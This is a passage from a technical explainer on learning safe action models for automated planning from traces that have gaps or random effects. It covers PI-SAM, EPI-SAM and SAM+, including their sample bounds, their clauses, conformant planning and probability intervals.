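Le and colleagues measured how many transitions PI-SAM needed to learn the preconditions exactly in five benchmark domains, including the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They masked values at random and used SAM when every value was visible. The table also gives each increase over SAM.

| Domain | Visibility 1.0 (SAM) | Visibility 0.3 | Increase at 0.3 | Visibility 0.1 | Increase at 0.1 |
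|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 10 times | 95 | 95 times |
| Npuzzle | 1 | 9 | 9 times | 92 | 92 times |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 10.5 times | 355 | 89 times |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 10.2 times | 476 | 95 times |
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 9.2 times | 563 | 94 times |

If the requirement grows with the inverse square of the visibility, it should increase by a factor of 11 at visibility 0.3 and 100 at visibility 0.1. The measured factors are 9 to 10.5 and 89 to 95, which support the bound's dependence on η quite well. However, the bound's absolute numbers are far too pessimistic for these domains. At the average trace lengths in the experiments, 563 transitions in Sokoban correspond to about 20 traces, and 95 in Hanoi to about three.

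The symbol η has two meanings in the original paper. In the theorem, it is the probability that a fluent is visible both before and after an action. In the experiments, it is the probability that a single value is visible, so the theorem's η is the square of the experimental one. The paper also calls the experimental η a "masking probability", although it labels full visibility as η = 1.0. Similarly, it states that masking each literal with probability α gives α²-bounded concealment, which is true only if α is the probability that a literal is visible. If α were the probability of masking, the bound would be (1 − α)². The measurements fit only if the experimental η is the probability of visibility. If 10% of the values had been missing, PI-SAM should have needed about 1.2 times as many transitions as SAM, but it needed about 90 times as many.

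### When bounded concealment fails

PI-SAM's safety proof uses only visible values, so the algorithm's safety does not depend on the assumption of bounded concealment. If that assumption is false, every plan the planner finds still works, but the planner may find very few.

The experiments hide facts independently at random, which is a favourable case for PI-SAM. Real sensor failures often have systematic causes. Suppose the robot's arm blocks its camera whenever it turns the key, so that the door is never visible immediately after open-door. Then η is zero, even if the door is visible in 95% of all recorded states. PI-SAM keeps both door-open and ¬door-open as preconditions of open-door, so it never allows the action. The state after open-door is also the state before the next action, so if the robot always enters immediately, PI-SAM cannot learn to use enter either.

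The robot that sees only the room it is in has the same problem. When it moves from room 2 to room 0, it can see whether the box is in room 2 only before the move, and whether the box is in room 0 only after it. PI-SAM would therefore never allow the robot to change rooms, even if the box had nothing to do with the move. Juba and Mirka can work out where the unseen box is because they already know what the robot's actions do, which is what PI-SAM is supposed to learn.

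How much PI-SAM learns depends on when values are visible as well as how often. If a recorder saves only every second state, each value is visible half the time, but no fluent is ever visible both before and after an action, so PI-SAM learns nothing from any number of traces. Independent gaps at the same rate would give η = 0.25. Long gaps can do less harm than short ones. If a sensor works throughout 30% of the recordings and is off throughout the rest, η is 0.3 instead of the 0.09 that independent gaps would give, and the bound for the reference domain falls from 12,500 traces to about 3,800.

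Michael's *Causal Learnability* points out that slow sensors can cause the harmful kind of gap, because they may prevent an agent from sensing the direct effects of its actions while it learns. Even complete states before and after an action are enough only because PI-SAM assumes that effects are plain lists of literals. *On the Learnability of Causal Domains* (Michael, 2007) gives an example in which pressing a button switches on a light through states that the agent never sees, as the current starts to flow and the wire heats up. For general chains of causes like this, the paper proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the outcome, even if the agent sees the complete first and last states and may choose its own experiments.

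Gaps that depend on the hidden value can do less damage. For example, a thermometer might stop working whenever a machine overheats. PI-SAM can still learn from the recordings made at normal temperatures, and its model allows most actions under those conditions. The model keeps "not overheated" as a precondition of every action and never allows an action that always causes overheating, so the planner misses solutions that pass through an overheated state but can still find the others. PI-SAM does not infer overheating from a missing reading, as a person might, because a missing value could have any cause.

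Users can test part of the assumption by counting, for each action and fluent, how many transitions show the fluent's value both before and after the action. If the count is zero, PI-SAM cannot learn about that combination from the available traces, and a sensor may need to be moved or replaced. But high counts do not prove that the assumption holds. If all the visible temperature readings are normal, the machine may never have overheated, or the thermometer may have failed each time it did. The recordings would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the thermometer itself.

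## EPI-SAM: reasoning across gaps in a trace

When a recorder misses the state between take-key and open-door, PI-SAM learns nothing about the door, even if the trace shows it closed before the two actions and open after them. At least one of the actions must have opened it, and Le and colleagues designed their other algorithm, Extended PI-SAM (EPI-SAM), to use such evidence.

EPI-SAM encodes what the traces imply about effects as logical clauses. It then works out which preconditions it can drop and passes any remaining uncertainty on to the planner. Its output is therefore a planning problem with unknown facts, whereas SAM and PI-SAM return an ordinary action model.

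### Effects as clauses

For each action and literal, EPI-SAM uses a statement that is true if the literal is an effect of the action. A clause requires at least one of several such statements, or their negations, to hold, and the complete list of clauses is a CNF formula. The first clauses rule out actions that make a literal both true and false. EPI-SAM then looks at each stretch of a trace that ends with a visible value of a fluent and has no other visible value of it except possibly at the start. For the literal that is true at the end of the stretch, it applies three rules:

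- **Cause.** If the literal was false at the start, at least one action in the stretch has it as an effect.
- **Last action.** The last action in the stretch does not make the literal false.
- **Restoration.** If an action in the stretch makes the literal false, a later action in the stretch makes it true again.

In the door example, the cause rule gives the clause "take-key opens the door or open-door opens the door". By the last-action rule, open-door does not close the door. The restoration rule adds that if take-key closes the door, open-door opens it, which here already follows from the cause clause. Each action could open the door, close it or leave it unchanged, and the clauses allow four of the nine combinations.

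If another trace shows the door closed right after take-key, the last-action rule implies that take-key does not open it, so open-door must. This inference works even if both traces come from a recorder that saves only every second state, from which PI-SAM learns nothing.

The restoration rule matters when a fluent has the same value on both sides of a gap. One example is the robot that sees only the room it is in, which PI-SAM would never allow to change rooms. It sees a box, leaves, comes back and sees the box again. If leaving removed the box, coming back must have restored it. On another round trip, the room is empty both times, so coming back does not put a box there. The two trips together prove that leaving does not remove the box, although no single transition shows this.

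### Preconditions by contradiction

Like SAM, EPI-SAM starts with every literal as a precondition of every action. It deletes a literal that is visibly false before the action, whether or not the trace shows the value afterwards. This would be unsafe for PI-SAM, as in the self-closing door example. If the only recorded use of enter shows the door open before the action and nothing about the door afterwards, EPI-SAM allows enter in that state, but its clauses do not determine whether enter closes the door. A plan can then use enter to get inside, but cannot rely on the door's position afterwards.

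EPI-SAM also deletes a literal if requiring it would contradict the traces. In one of the three masked transitions that PI-SAM processed in the previous section, the lamp is masked before open-door and on afterwards. In another, it is off both before and after. Suppose open-door required the lamp to be off. Then the lamp went from off to on in the first transition, so open-door must switch it on. But the lamp stayed off in the second, so ¬lamp-on cannot be a precondition.

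EPI-SAM ends up with has-key and ¬inside as the preconditions of open-door, exactly what SAM learned from the complete transitions.

The general procedure for an action and a literal works as follows:

1. Copy the traces and mark the literal as true before every use of the action.
2. Look for any action after which the fluent is sometimes true and sometimes false. Such an action cannot affect the fluent, because an effect would produce the same value every time.
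3. The fluent must then have the same value before and after that action. If two known values differ, delete the literal from the preconditions. Otherwise, carry the known value across the action and return to step 2.

Carrying values across masked states lets the search reason over several steps. Suppose the lamp is visibly off before take-key and masked between take-key and open-door. If open-door required the lamp to be on, take-key would have had to turn it on. But if another trace shows the lamp off after take-key, then take-key cannot turn it on. The lamp was therefore still off when the robot opened the door, so open-door cannot require it to be on.

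Checking whether a set of clauses has a solution can take exponential time in general. Le and colleagues show that this simple procedure is enough here, because actions' effects on one fluent don't constrain their effects on another. This would not hold if actions had conditional effects. EPI-SAM's learning time is proportional to the number of actions times the number of fluents times the number of transitions. For 1,000 traces of 20 steps in the reference domain, that is about a million basic operations, five times as many as for PI-SAM.

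### A plan for every remaining case

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal under every possibility the planner cannot rule out. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define it as a sequence that is an ordinary plan from each possible start state. In most conformant problems, the unknowns are facts about the world, such as where an object is. In EPI-SAM, they also include facts about the actions.

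EPI-SAM creates a hidden fluent for each pair of an action and a literal, such as "take-key opens the door". The start state gives the true values of the ordinary fluents and allows any values of the hidden ones that satisfy the clauses. Each action has the learned preconditions and a set of conditional effects, each of which makes a literal true if the corresponding hidden fluent is true. No action changes a hidden fluent, so each possible start state represents one set of effects that fits the traces. A conformant plan has to work for all of them.

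The following traces, without the lamp, are enough for a complete example:

| Trace | Recorded states and actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | no key, door closed, outside → *take-key* → key, door masked, outside → *open-door* → key, door open, outside |
| 2 | key, door closed, outside → *open-door* → key, door masked, outside |
| 3 | key, door open, outside → *open-door* → key, door open, outside → *enter* → key, door open, inside |

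PI-SAM cannot use take-key here, because no trace shows the door both before and after it. EPI-SAM learns these preconditions:

- take-key: ¬has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside
- open-door: has-key, ¬inside
- enter: has-key, door-open, ¬inside

The robot uses open-door with the door closed in trace 2 and with the door open in trace 3, so the door's position is not a precondition of that action. Take-key certainly produces has-key, and enter certainly produces inside, but it is still uncertain which action opens the door.

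In the new problem, the robot is outside a closed door without the key, and the goal is to be inside. The plan take-key, open-door, enter leads to the same result in all four cases that the clauses allow:

| Effect of take-key on the door | Effect of open-door on the door | Door after take-key | Door after open-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens it | opens it | open | open |
| opens it | none | open | open |
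| none | opens it | closed | open |
| closes it | opens it | closed | open |

The robot can use open-door whatever the door's position, and the door is always open when the robot tries to enter. The shorter plan (take-key, enter) fails in the two cases where the door is still closed after take-key, so a conformant planner rejects it.

A planner needs to reason by cases to find the longer one. Palacios and Geffner translate conformant problems into classical ones by adding facts of the form "if t was true at the start, L is true now". In this example, t could be "take-key opens the door" or "open-door opens the door". The door is open after the first two actions under either assumption, and the cause clause guarantees that at least one assumption is true. An extra action in the translated problem merges the two cases and adds the fact that the door is open.

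Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) had already dealt with hidden facts about actions in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, but they started from a model in which a person had marked some preconditions and effects as merely possible. They rated a plan by the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. In one of their examples, a plan succeeds in six of eight equally likely models, so its rating is 3/4. EPI-SAM derives the possible models from traces and accepts only plans that succeed in all of them.

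### Safety and the strength theorem

EPI-SAM's plans are safe. The real action model fits the traces, so its effects satisfy all the clauses and are among the cases that each plan has to cover. EPI-SAM also never deletes a real precondition, so every action in the plan is applicable when it is executed. Any plan that PI-SAM's model allows is also a conformant plan in EPI-SAM's problem, so PI-SAM's bound on the number of traces under bounded concealment applies to EPI-SAM too, as long as the planner has enough time.

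Le and colleagues also prove a theorem that, as they describe it, means any algorithm that solves a problem EPI-SAM cannot solve must be unsafe. The proof uses two facts. For every precondition that EPI-SAM keeps, some model that fits the traces requires it. For every set of effects that satisfies the clauses, some model that fits the traces has exactly those effects. A competing model that drops one of these preconditions, or accepts a plan that fails under one of these sets of effects, will be wrong if the corresponding model is the real one.

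This argument does not cover every possible method. Without trace 2, no trace in the example shows the robot using open-door while the door is visibly closed. EPI-SAM then keeps door-open as a precondition of open-door, because the door might already have been open when the robot used open-door in trace 1. Since take-key may not have opened the door, EPI-SAM's problem no longer has a solution.

The plan take-key, open-door, enter is nevertheless certain to work. The new problem starts in the same state as trace 1. Effects are deterministic, so repeating take-key and open-door must lead to the state with the key in hand and the door open. Trace 3 shows that enter works in that state. A program that only joins recorded steps together would find this safe plan.

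EPI-SAM misses the plan because it learns preconditions and effects separately. In some models that fit the traces, open-door requires an open door, and in others, take-key leaves the door closed. No single model has both properties, because trace 1 would then be impossible, but EPI-SAM's problem combines them. The theorem therefore holds for methods that give each action a fixed list of preconditions and check it against the current state, but not for methods that also consider how the agent reached that state.

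Hidden facts for preconditions, together with a clause such as "if open-door requires an open door, take-key opens it", could close this gap. Nguyen and colleagues use such facts and mention correlations where one action has a certain precondition whenever another has a certain effect. They limit their method to uncorrelated preconditions and effects to keep the presentation simple.

### The work left to the planner

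Learning takes polynomial time, but the planner may then have to consider very many cases. Deciding whether a classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) proved that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for conformant planning, so the memory needed can be exponential. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that this holds even if all actions are deterministic.

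The increase comes from having to track sets of states. With n facts, there are 2^n states but 2^(2^n) sets of states, and Haslum and Jonsson's upper limit on the length of a shortest plan is as large as the number of sets. Limiting the search to plans of polynomial length helps but does not remove the difference. Finding such a plan is NP-complete in classical planning and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in conformant planning, according to the survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022). Σ₂ᵖ covers tasks that involve finding a candidate and checking it against every case, where the number of cases may be exponential.

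These results cover all conformant problems, and EPI-SAM's problems are easier than the hardest of them. In EPI-SAM's problems, the unknown facts never change, and the effects of actions depend only on those facts. In any one case, the most recent action that affects the door determines its position, so earlier uses of that action no longer matter. What a planner can know about the state after a sequence of actions therefore depends only on the order in which it last used each action. The five actions of the reference domain give 326 such orders, including the empty one, so a shortest plan has at most 325 steps.

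A program can search these orders and check each one against all the cases using polynomial memory. Deciding whether EPI-SAM's problem has a plan is therefore in PSPACE, like classical planning. Haslum and Jonsson had already proved this for deterministic actions without conditional effects.

An algorithm that uses polynomial memory can still take exponential time. Twenty actions can be ordered in more than 10^18 ways, and a general-purpose conformant planner may not exploit this structure. Palacios and Geffner's translation can also produce an exponentially large classical problem. Its size depends on the conformant width, which is roughly the number of separate uncertainties that affect a single precondition or goal. The width is small in most benchmark problems, and a planner based on the translation won the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. However, if masking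 leaves long gaps in the traces, EPI-SAM's clauses can link many actions at once.

### Agents that can look while they act

A conformant plan does not use anything the agent could observe during execution. If the agent has working sensors, the same problem can serve almost unchanged as a contingent planning problem. The solution is a tree of actions that branches on what the agent observes.

In the example, the robot could take the key and look at the door. If the door is open, the robot enters. If not, take-key does not open the door, so open-door must, and the robot uses open-door before entering. This saves a step when the door is already open.

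Observation can also make an unsolvable problem solvable. Suppose trace 3 began with enter, so that no trace showed the robot using open-door on an open door. EPI-SAM would then allow open-door only when the door is closed. No conformant plan would exist, because the door might be open after take-key. The tree above would still work, since it uses open-door only after the robot has observed that the door is closed.

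Contingent planning is, in general, harder still. Rintanen proved that deciding whether a plan exists is EXP-complete if the agent observes the whole state, and 2-EXP-complete (complete for doubly exponential time) if it observes only part of it. EPI-SAM's problem is partially observable, because the agent sees the door but not the facts about which action opens it.

The result is more favourable if the agent learns everything about an action by using it once. In *Planning with Uncertain Action Models*, Percassi, Saetti and Scala (2026) study agents that know a list of possible effects for each action and discover which of them is real when they first use the action. They prove that planning for such agents is PSPACE-complete, and translate the problem into a classical planning problem of polynomial size. In their experiments, computing times still rose rapidly in domains where the number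 of possible models grows exponentially.

EPI-SAM's problems do not quite fit this description. When the robot uses open-door on an open door, it does not find out whether the action would have opened a closed one. Percassi and colleagues also let the effects of different actions vary independently. In the door example, that would add a case in which neither take-key nor open-door opens the door. Trace 1 rules this case out, and no plan could handle it.

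### Experiments with a simplified version

Le and colleagues compared PI-SAM, FAMA and a simplified version of EPI-SAM, called EPI-SAM*, on ten benchmark planning domains. They masked values at random, leaving each value visible with probability 0.3 or 0.1. They needed the simplified version because they wanted to check individual transitions against each learned model, and EPI-SAM does not produce an ordinary model.

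EPI-SAM* keeps only the effects it can derive with certainty from the clauses by unit propagation, a simple form of inference. It discards the remaining alternatives, such as "take-key or open-door opens the door", and returns an ordinary action model. Le and colleagues state that this version is unsafe. In the self-closing door example, EPI-SAM* would allow enter but leave out the possibility that enter closes the door.

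For preconditions, precision is the share of steps allowed by the learned model that are actually possible, and recall is the share of possible steps that the model allows. In the table, the value before each slash is for visibility 0.3 and the value after is for 0.1. All results are averages of three runs. PI-SAM and EPI-SAM* had a precision of 1.00 throughout.

| Domain | Traces | FAMA precision | FAMA recall | PI-SAM recall | EPI-SAM* recall |
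|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3 / 6 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
| Depot | 5 / 8 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Ferry | 3 / 6 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Floortile | 5 / 9 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Gripper | 5 / 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
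| Hanoi | 1 / 1 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Npuzzle | 1 / 1 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Parking | 6 / 8 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Sokoban | 2 / 5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Transport | 5 / 9 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

The cautious learners mostly matched or exceeded FAMA's recall, even though caution might be expected to make them allow far fewer steps. FAMA had higher recall than EPI-SAM* only in Ferry at visibility 0.1, for both preconditions (1.00 against 0.95) and effects (1.00 against 0.90). At that visibility, FAMA also had slightly higher precondition recall than PI-SAM in Blocks and Parking. In Ferry, however, a fifth of the steps FAMA's model allowed were impossible.

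The number of traces used probably favoured FAMA. Le and colleagues stopped adding traces when FAMA's results began to decline or when it reached the 60-second time limit, which happened in six domains at visibility 0.1. More traces can only improve PI-SAM. In Blocks at visibility 0.3, its precondition recall rose from 0.90 with three traces to 0.93 with seven, while FAMA's went from 0.90 to 0.88 and back to 0.90.

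Some of the table's figures for visibility 0.1 are hard to reconcile with the same paper's measurements of how much data PI-SAM needs. Those measurements correspond to about three traces in Hanoi and 20 in Sokoban, but the table reports perfect precision and recall from one trace in Hanoi and five in Sokoban. The paper does not explain the difference.

Perfect precision doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since EPI-SAM* also achieves it. Precision drops when a model allows an impossible step or lists a false effect, but not when it leaves out a real effect, even though that omission can also make a plan fail.

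EPI-SAM* improved on PI-SAM's recall by at most 0.03 for both preconditions and effects. Random masking leaves little room for improvement because every fluent is eventually visible both before and after every action. EPI-SAM should have a much larger advantage when the gaps are systematic, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

The EPI-SAM paper argues that EPI-SAM* gives a lower bound for the full algorithm, because EPI-SAM can draw every conclusion that EPI-SAM* draws. This argument is reasonable for what the algorithm learns from the traces. But the experiments do not include the full EPI-SAM with a conformant planner, so they do not measure how many problems it solves or how long planning takes.

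## SAM+: independent random effects and probability intervals

PI-SAM and EPI-SAM handle gaps in the traces but still assume that an action always has the same effects. A real lock may stick, so that turning the key opens the door on only three attempts out of four. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) extended SAM to such actions with an algorithm called SAM+, which again needs complete traces. For each possible effect of an action, SAM+ computes an interval that very probably contains the effect's true probability. A planner can then use these intervals to look for the behaviour with the best guaranteed chance of success.

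The planner now produces a policy, which assigns an action to each state the robot may encounter. A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because no one can predict how many times the robot will have to turn the key.

### What a failed attempt no longer proves

Suppose the robot turns the key and the door stays closed. Under SAM's Rule 2, a literal that is false after an action is not one of its effects, which would wrongly imply that open-door does not open doors when the lock had only stuck. Rule 3 holds in a weaker form, in which a literal that becomes true is a possible effect of the action but not necessarily a certain one. Rule 1 is unchanged. A literal that was false when the robot took the action is still not a precondition, because chance affects only what an action does, not whether the robot can take it.

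Without Rule 2, SAM's safety proof fails, because it requires every real effect missing from the model to be among the model's preconditions. If a door's lock sometimes sticks, for example, SAM learns an unsafe model whether or not the traces include a success. When they contain only failed attempts, the door is closed before and after each one, so SAM learns that the robot can use open-door on a closed door and that nothing will happen. After a single success, SAM learns that the action always opens the door.

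More traces reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. If the key snaps once in a million turns, a thousand traces will probably not show it. More generally, without further assumptions, a finite sample from a random process cannot rule out an outcome of arbitrarily small probability (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*).

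SAM+ uses the same preconditions as SAM, so any action that the model allows is certain to be applicable. Its guarantee about effects is weaker, because the model gives only intervals for their probabilities, and these intervals have a small chance of being wrong.

### Why the effects have to be independent

SAM+ relies on the independent effects assumption. If a literal ℓ is false, action a makes it true with a probability q(ℓ) that does not depend on the rest of the state, and each effect occurs independently of the others. If E is the set of literals that a can make true in the current state, the probability that exactly the subset E′ becomes true is the product of q(ℓ) for every ℓ in E′ and 1 − q(ℓ) for every other ℓ in E.

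For example, suppose that open-door opens the door with probability 0.75 and snaps the key with probability 0.1. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Key snaps | Key survives |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Door stays closed | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Without an assumption such as independent effects, the model is too large to learn. Each action could have a different distribution over the 2^|F| possible next states in each of the 2^|F| current states, so a model would need |A| · 2^|F| · (2^|F| − 1) parameters, or roughly |A| · 4^|F|. For the reference domain, with 5 actions and 10 fluents, that is about 5.2 million. With independent effects, the same domain needs only one parameter per action and literal, or 100 in total.

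Juba and Stern illustrate the difficulty with a combination lock whose fluents encode the combination. An action may have an effect only in the state with the correct setting, so a learner that assumes no structure has to try the actions in nearly all states. The number of trials grows with 2^|F||A|.

The independence assumption excludes effects that occur together. If a robot drops a full glass, the glass breaks and the water spills, but a model with independent effects also predicts that the glass sometimes breaks without spilling. Juba and Stern suggest treating a small group of linked fluents as a single fluent with several values. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, replace the assumption. Juba and Stern also expect SAM+ to extend easily to lifted actions, under the same injective binding assumption as SAM, and to effects that depend on a small, fixed number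 of fluents. They leave open whether SAM+ can handle continuous quantities or changes that no action causes.

### The three intervals

To estimate q(ℓ), SAM+ looks only at transitions in which ℓ was false before the action. If the door is already open, turning the key reveals nothing about how well it opens doors. Let n be the number of recorded uses of the action with ℓ false beforehand, and k the number of these in which ℓ became true. The interval depends on the outcome:

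| Outcome in the traces | Interval for q(ℓ) |
|---|---|
| always (k = n) | [1 − ln(1/δ′)/n, 1] |
| sometimes (0 < k < n) | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) |
| never (k = 0) | [0, ln(1/δ′)/n] |

SAM+ cuts off any part of an interval that lies below 0 or above 1. If n is zero, the interval is [0, 1], which provides no information. This does no harm because ℓ was true before every recorded use, so it is still a precondition and the model never allows the action when ℓ is false.

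The parameter δ′ limits the chance that any one interval misses the true probability. There are 2|F||A| intervals, one for each action-literal pair. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so SAM+ sets δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|) to keep the total at most δ. In the reference domain, with δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.0005.

An effect that occurs on 150 of 200 chances then gets the interval 0.75 ± 0.144, or [0.606, 0.894]. One that occurs on all 200 gets [0.962, 1], and one that never occurs gets [0, 0.038]. SAM+ computes all the counts in one pass, in time proportional to the number of transitions times the number of fluents.

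The "sometimes" interval comes from the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. If n independent trials each succeed with probability q, the observed share k/n differs from q by γ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2γ²n). The steps of a trace are not independent, because the outcome of one action influences which action comes next. But given all earlier steps, the difference between a step's outcome (1 or 0) and its probability still averages zero. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives the same bound for martingales. Setting 2e^(−2γ²n) equal to δ′ and solving for γ gives the formula in the table.

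The other two intervals are simple to derive. If q is at least x, the chance that the effect fails to occur n times in a row is at most (1 − x)^n, which is at most e^(−xn). This last bound equals δ′ when x = ln(1/δ′)/n, which is the upper end of the "never" interval. Exchanging success and failure gives the "always" interval.

The intervals from the special formulas soon become much narrower than those from the general formula, because their width shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. For an effect that occurs on all 200 chances, the general formula would give [0.856, 1]. In the reference domain, the special formulas give narrower intervals from 14 chances onwards.

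### Two problems in the published intervals

The condition printed in the paper for the "always" interval differs from the one in the table above. It requires that ℓ became true at least once and was true after every use in which it was already true *before*. This appears to be a slip, because the proof requires ℓ to be false before the use. An open door stays open when the robot turns the key, so the sticking lock meets the printed condition. A program that follows the paper would therefore give the lock's effect the interval [0.962, 1] despite 50 failures in 200 attempts.

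A more technical problem is that the inequality holds for a number of trials fixed in advance, but in SAM+ this number can depend on the outcomes. For example, a demonstrator may stop turning the key as soon as the door opens, and Juba and Stern allow a recording to end based on any property of the trace so far. Their proof treats the number of trials as a valid stopping time and applies the inequality at that point. Kueffner and colleagues show that this step is not sound in general. If someone keeps collecting data and checks an interval of this type after every observation, the interval can be certain to exclude the true value at some point.

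One fix is to divide δ′ among all values of n, for instance by allowing an error probability of δ′/(n(n + 1)) at each n, since these shares add up to δ′. The interval for 150 successes in 200 then widens from 0.75 ± 0.144 to 0.75 ± 0.217. Kueffner and colleagues describe more refined methods, called confidence sequences, which also remain valid at every n but give narrower intervals in the long run. The "always" and "never" formulas need no fix because they can fail only if the data begin with an unbroken run of a certain length, and such a run has probability at most δ′ however long the recording continues.

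The "sometimes" interval is also wider than necessary for a fixed n. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares the same Hoeffding interval with alternatives designed for yes-or-no outcomes. One alternative, the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, gives about 0.63 to 0.84 for the sticking lock, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for SAM+. In that paper, combining better intervals with knowledge of a system's structure reduced the number of samples needed to check random systems by up to a factor of about 100.

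### A robot that fetches coffee

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) works through a small case by hand. A robot has to fetch coffee from a shop on a rainy day without getting wet. If it leaves the office without an umbrella, it gets wet with probability 0.9. This action occurs in three of the four traces, and the robot gets wet in one of them.

From these traces, SAM+ learns five preconditions for the action: the robot is in the office, is dry, has no umbrella, and has no coffee, and the user has no coffee. Only being in the office and having no umbrella are real preconditions. The formula gives 1/3 ± 0.71 for the probability of getting wet, an interval that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If each trace occurs 100 times, the margin shrinks to 0.07.

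The resulting interval, roughly 0.26 to 0.40, is far from the real value of 0.9. This happens because the formula assumes that the traces are random samples, and equal numbers of all four traces would be extremely unlikely in this domain. Juba and Stern point out that the trace in which the robot gets wet immediately should be the most common. With 895 copies of that trace and 105 of the other two, the estimate is about 0.9. Removing duplicate traces or selecting an equal number of each type would introduce the same error.

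The example also allows each interval a 10% chance of error. For a 90% probability that all the intervals in the domain are correct, the margin after 100 copies would have to be 0.11.

### Planning for the worst case

SAM+ expresses its intervals in an extension of PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, which extends PDDL with random effects. The resulting interval model represents every PPDDL model whose probabilities lie within the intervals. A cautious planner looks for the policy with the highest success probability in whichever of these models is worst for that policy. Juba and Stern call this the maximin success probability.

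They refer to a planning method by Delgado, Sanner and de Barros, in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, who describe the task as a game against Nature. The planner selects an action, and Nature then selects the permitted probabilities that do the most damage. For the aim of reaching a goal, the value V(s) of a state is 1 if the goal holds there. Otherwise, it is

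V(s) = max over actions a, min over permitted P, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A planner can start from rough values and apply this equation repeatedly until they settle.

Suppose the robot could also push the door, and that pushing opened it on 9 of 10 recorded attempts. This 90% rate is higher than the key's 75%, but the interval for so few attempts extends from 0.26 to 1. The key has a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.606, so the cautious planner uses the key. If the robot has time for a second attempt, the guarantee rises to about 0.83. It would be 0.845 if a failed attempt were certain to change nothing. But turning the key might sometimes make the robot lose its key or move it into the room, and either would prevent another try. The 200 recorded attempts without these effects do not rule them out.

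These unobserved effects can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the reference domain, each of the nine other fluents could change with probability up to 0.038, even if none changed in 200 uses. If the rest of the plan needs all nine to keep their values, the guaranteed probability that the door opens and nothing else changes is only 0.606 × 0.962⁹, or about 0.43.

Worst-case planning is also harder to compute than ordinary planning. The planner must find the worst-case probability for each fluent, and the probability of the next state is the product of these, so every update involves a nonlinear optimisation problem. Delgado and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck. By using the structure of the fluents, they made planning up to about 100 times faster than methods that list every state separately.

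*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) proved that the worst case always occurs at the ends of the intervals. For ten true-or-false fluents, a planner could therefore check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each state and action. The paper also gives a faster method that slightly enlarges the set of models, so its result may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. It argues that earlier approximate methods, including the one by Delgado and colleagues, do not guarantee a lower limit on a policy's performance. SAM+ needs that limit because an overestimated guarantee would defeat its purpose. Juba and Stern mention a simple alternative that is always conservative, which is to multiply the lowest permitted probabilities along each trace that reaches the goal and add up the products.

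### Matching the demonstrators

With probability at least 1 − δ over the traces, all the intervals contain the true probabilities. The real domain is then one of the models the planner considered, so every policy succeeds with at least its guaranteed probability. The theorem bounds the success rate rather than the outcome of a single run, so a policy with a guaranteed success probability of 0.8 may still fail one time in five.

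Juba and Stern assess the learned model's completeness by comparing it with the demonstrators, the people or programs whose runs appear in the traces. As with SAM, the problems come from a fixed distribution, but the traces now include runs that miss the goal. Let p be the probability that a run reaches its goal and L the average number of steps. The probability p reflects chance in both the draw of the problem and the execution. If half of all problems are unsolvable and the demonstrators solve the others 80% of the time, p is 0.4.

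With enough traces, the policies from the SAM+ model have an average guaranteed success probability of at least p − ε. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the traces. The policies may well do better than the demonstrators, because the planner looks for the best policy that the data support. A sufficient number of traces is

m ≥ 4096|A|²|F|³L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ).

The proof combines three requirements, each of which contributes a factor. The table also gives their values in the reference domain for L = 10:

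| Requirement | Factor | Reference domain |
|---|---|---|
| enough traces with each action that matters | 8\|A\|/ε | 400 |
| enough of these with a given literal false beforehand | 32\|A\|\|F\|/ε | 16,000 |
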